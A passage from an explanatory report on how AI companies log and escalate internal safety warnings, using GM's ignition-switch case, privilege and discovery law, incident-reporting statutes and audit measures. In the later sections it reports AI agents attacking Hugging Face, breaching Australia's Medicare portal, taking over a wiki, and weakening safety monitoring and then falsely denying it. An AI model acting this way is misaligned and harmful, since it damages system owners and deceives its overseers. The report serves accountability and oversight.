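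GM's board hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes a February 2005 notice that told dealers the engine could "stall". A bulletin that December left the word out. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), the manager who drafted the bulletin told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the cars. Others at GM worried that the word would attract the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which also received the bulletin.

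In training material from 2008, GM told staff to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". David Friedman, then acting head of NHTSA, objected that engineers need words such as "defect" and "dangerous" to warn their superiors clearly (Friedman (2014), in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*).

In 2004 and 2005, GM engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience to customers, partly because they didn't know that turning the switch also disabled the airbags. The word list can't explain this first mistake, but cautious language would have made it harder for later readers to see that the classification was wrong.

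Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers disapproved of notes. Valukas found no lawyer who had told them not to take notes and no document containing such an instruction. Staff had passed the belief on to one another for years. As a result, many committees left no clear record of who had attended or what they had decided.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. A log makes this harder because it names one person and a date for each action. If nobody will accept an action, the empty field shows that the group hasn't really agreed to it.

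Some critics dispute parts of Valukas's account. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accused him of leaving out evidence that senior managers considered stalling a safety defect, and called the report, in effect, "a corporate defense against criminal charges". ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, questioned whether his criticism of GM's legal department was fair. These disputes mostly concern who knew what and who was to blame. The evidence about language is stronger because NHTSA obtained the training material itself.

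GM admitted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* that it had failed to report the defect within the five working days required by law, and agreed to pay $35 million. That was the legal maximum at the time, but only about $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars in the US recall. GM later paid $900 million to resolve a criminal case.

The order also changed how GM handled warnings. GM had to disavow its training advice about words and, for a year, send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering. It could no longer postpone a meeting about a recall because it hadn't found the exact cause or a remedy. An AI company could adopt this last rule immediately. The invented company doesn't need to know which reward signal made version B encourage delusions before deciding whether to release that version.

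### What legal privilege covers

In the United States, sending a warning to a lawyer may keep the message out of court, but it does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Attorney–client privilege protects confidential messages in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared because the company expects a lawsuit.

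In the invented case, a message asking the company's lawyer whether the law requires a report would probably be privileged. The test results, the support emails and the chief executive's decision to launch would probably not be, even if someone had copied a lawyer on them. In EU competition investigations, even legal advice from a company's own staff lawyers isn't privileged.

The company owns the privilege and can give it up. Every page of Valukas's report carried the label "Privileged and Confidential", but GM agreed to give NHTSA a complete copy, and the public soon read it too. In 2015 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that GM could still withhold the lawyers' notes of their interviews. Because the company chooses what to disclose, an employee who speaks to a company lawyer can't be sure who will learn what they said.

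The safest arrangement is to record the facts, the decision and the safety reasons in the log and keep legal advice in a separate document. If the log contains legal advice, lawyers may restrict access to the log, and engineers may be unable to see the evidence they need.

### Whether a written record protects a company

When someone sues a company in the United States, both sides usually have to hand over relevant documents. Written warnings can help the people suing by showing that the company knew about a danger. This is why internal messages from Meta's child-safety staff appeared in New Mexico's case against the company.

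Authorities can also ask a company to preserve internal warnings before any lawsuit begins. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents, including any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards for testing. They warned that a court could punish the company for failing to do so, and demanded that it not retaliate against whistleblowers. The preservation request would cover the emails from the two employees who complained about unmonitored tests.

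Writing less down would not remove the evidence. Lawyers can question employees under oath, and people who sue over a chatbot often have their own copies of the conversations. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) mentions several lawsuits that quote transcripts of chatbots encouraging or assisting suicide. Employees also talk to the press. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI about an employee's remark to Time magazine that the attack felt like a big warning shot to outsiders but that related incidents had happened internally.

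In many negligence cases, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care given what it knew or should have known. A company without records could still lose because it should have known about the danger, and it would have little evidence that it had tried to find out. The invented log would at least show that the company put the launch on hold within two days of receiving the concern, consulted a psychiatrist, and heard the head of safety's objection on appeal.

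An opposing lawyer could also quote the same log against the company, because it shows that the chief executive accepted that version B might worsen about ten cases of delusion. Jurors may resent such a calculation even when it is careful. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 mock jurors cases in which companies had weighed safety against cost. Doing the analysis did not protect the companies, and jurors tended to award higher damages when a company had placed a higher value on each life.

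A reasoned record therefore doesn't guarantee a better result in court. It helps most when the company acted sensibly and can prove it, but it hurts a company that understood a warning and ignored it. The second effect benefits the public, since executives who must sign their reasons have a motive to find good ones. For the company, the stronger argument is that a clear warning may prevent the injury and therefore the lawsuit. Stubben and Welch's findings on internal reporting are consistent with this argument but don't prove it.

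### When a company must tell a government

Most cases in a signal log will never reach a government, because the reporting laws cover only severe events. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists three kinds that involve actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to injury or death.
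- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is injured or dies.

A model deceiving its developer to escape controls is also a critical safety incident if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to LawAI, a research institute, New York and Illinois define the term as California does.

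The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

| Rule | In force | Events that require a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The critical safety incidents described above | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
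| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; certain breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

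New York's 72-hour deadline can fall later than California's, although it looks much tougher. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats it as a separate state standard, but Berman and Oberfield (2025) explain in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident qualifies. If staff discovered an incident on 1 March and the company took three weeks to decide whether it qualified, California's deadline could pass on 16 March and New York's on 25 March. The EU's three-day rule for urgent drug problems has the same weakness. A log of when someone first learned the facts would help a regulator challenge such a delay.

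Reports to a state will be brief. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, New York's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and people harmed by an incident can't sue under it. The EU code requires more, including the cause of the incident and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses. Companies must keep the documents for at least five years.

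### Harms that fall outside the rules

A chatbot could harm hundreds of people without triggering a report in California or New York. Suppose version B worsens the delusions of 350 users, and ten of them go to hospital. SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophic risk require a single incident, and harm from separate conversations probably wouldn't count as one. The company also hasn't lost control of version B in any ordinary sense, because the chatbot is behaving as its training led it to.

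The EU rules could apply to only one of these users. The code covers serious harm to mental as well as physical health, so a company could have to report a hospital stay within 15 days if it had reason to think its model had contributed. But the company may never learn that a user went to hospital. The invented employee's original concern wouldn't qualify for reporting anywhere, because nobody was known to have been hurt.

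California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in danger or that the chatbot had become better at detecting them. The law doesn't require operators to report staff warnings or faults such as version B's.

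SB 53 may not cover even an attack by escaped models. In August 2026, an official from California's emergency office told a hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lawyers at LawAI thought it was far from clear whether the attack met the threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law, but later that month it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

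Lowering the threshold for everything would overwhelm the emergency office with minor cases. EMA warns drug companies of the same risk with its urgent channel. California could instead require a short periodic list of open safety signals, as NHTSA did with GM, and ask for details of the ones that looked serious. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

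From January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the report lists few incidents, that may be only because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow.

### OpenAI's published incidents and the Medicare delay

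Companies can disclose more than the law requires. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, the company described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

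Some disclosures came only after outsiders had found the evidence. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the episode renewed scrutiny of how transparent AI companies are about their models' failures.

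OpenAI then said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, and promised a framework within weeks (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). It also said it was working with dozens of regulators. The standards should specify who decides what to publish and how soon, because a company that decides case by case can always find a reason to wait.

The delay was more serious for Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

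The right remedy depends on when OpenAI's staff learned of the Medicare breach. If they didn't notice it for most of that time, the company needed better monitoring. The attorneys general made a similar complaint about the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its own models only after Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI. If staff knew about the Medicare breach in June, the company needed a rule that someone must promptly tell the owner of any system its agents enter. That duty shouldn't depend on how serious OpenAI thinks the breach is, because the owner knows more about what the system contains and may need to look for damage.

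All these cases concern agents that broke into systems or evaded controls. OpenAI publishes much less about conversations that harm users. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for user data other than conversation content, 146 requests for content, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation. It gives no figures for delusions, staff concerns or launches that the company delayed over a model's behaviour.

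### What inspectors find outside the log

A well-kept log can still mislead if important warnings never enter it. In 2012 British inspectors visited the drug company Roche and found about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme that nobody had assessed as possible side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths, though many of the patients were seriously ill. The European Medicines Agency later concluded that the failure had not changed the balance of benefits and risks for any of the medicines, but Roche couldn't have known that before someone read the reports.

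An auditor who checked only the cases in Roche's safety database would have missed these reports. Auditors at an AI company should therefore also start from the places where warnings arise. They could pick 50 support emails about distressing conversations, 50 messages from expert testers and 50 flagged chats, then count how many of those that deserved a check reached the log.

Drug companies also have to describe their signal process, and any performance indicators they use, in a master file (European Medicines Agency). An inspector can compare this description with what staff do. The same comparison at an AI company would show whether the published reporting policy matches employees' experience.

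### Measures and how people game them

The total number of concerns says little by itself, because it may rise when staff become more willing to report. Other measures are more useful, but managers can improve each of them without making anyone safer:

| Measure | What a bad result may reveal | How someone could game it | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | Nobody is responsible for new concerns | Send an automatic thank-you | Count only replies that describe a check |
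| Share of cases closed with reasons | Staff drop cases without deciding | Paste the same sentence into every entry | Have an outsider reassess a random sample |
| Share of overrides later reversed | Executives accept risks too easily | Discourage formal recommendations, so that there is nothing to override | Compare launches with testers' written votes |
| Test concerns that reach the right owner | Reports get lost on the way | Learn to recognise the tests and answer them first | Vary the writers, subjects and channels |
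| Staff survey | Employees don't know or trust the system | Survey only the teams that like it | Include contractors and people who have left |
| Old signals re-examined after an incident | The company dismissed a real warning | Define "related" so narrowly that no old signal qualifies | Let an outsider choose the cases |

Average reply times can hide the concerns that matter most. If a company answers nine concerns in a day and never answers the tenth, its median reply time is still one day. If it counts only the concerns it has answered, ignoring a difficult one makes its average look better than answering it late would. It should also publish the longest wait, including for concerns that are still open.

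Reassessing closed cases takes time, so auditors need to know how many to read. If 5% of closures were wrong, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79), and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time. The auditor must also be able to recognise a wrong closure, which may require repeating the test instead of just checking that the reasons sound sensible.

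The percentage of overrides that are later reversed is especially hard to interpret. A company that has never reversed one may have excellent judgement, or it may not re-examine its decisions. Reversing half of them could be a sign of reckless executives, but also of good monitoring that catches mistakes early. Since there will probably be only a few overrides a year, the board can review each one instead of relying on the percentage.

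Submitting test concerns is the most direct way to check whether the system works. NHTSA's consent order similarly required GM to work through hypothetical scenarios with the regulator to see whether its new procedures were effective. An AI company could submit 20 realistic concerns a year through different channels. If 16 reached the right person in time, the success rate would be 80%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Staff should know that tests happen, and the organisers should reveal each one quickly so that it doesn't delay a launch or take time from a real case.

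Surveys can reveal fears that aren't in any log, but people who distrust the company may not answer. If 40% of staff reply and 80% of those trust the system, the share of all staff who trust it could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, many people who generally felt comfortable speaking up had still kept quiet at least once. It may therefore be better to ask staff whether they have held back a safety concern in the past year, and why, than whether they feel comfortable speaking up.

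After an incident, someone should search the log for earlier signals of the same fault. OpenAI lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments (OpenAI). But a reviewer who knows about the incident will tend to find the earlier signals obvious. The company could give an outside reviewer the related cases mixed with unrelated ones from the same months, with the outcomes removed, and ask which deserved more investigation. If the reviewer picked the related cases no more often than the others, the original decisions may have been reasonable, and the company may need better tests more than it needs different managers. If the reviewer consistently picked them, the evidence at the time was probably strong enough to justify more investigation, and the company should find out why the people who saw it closed the cases.
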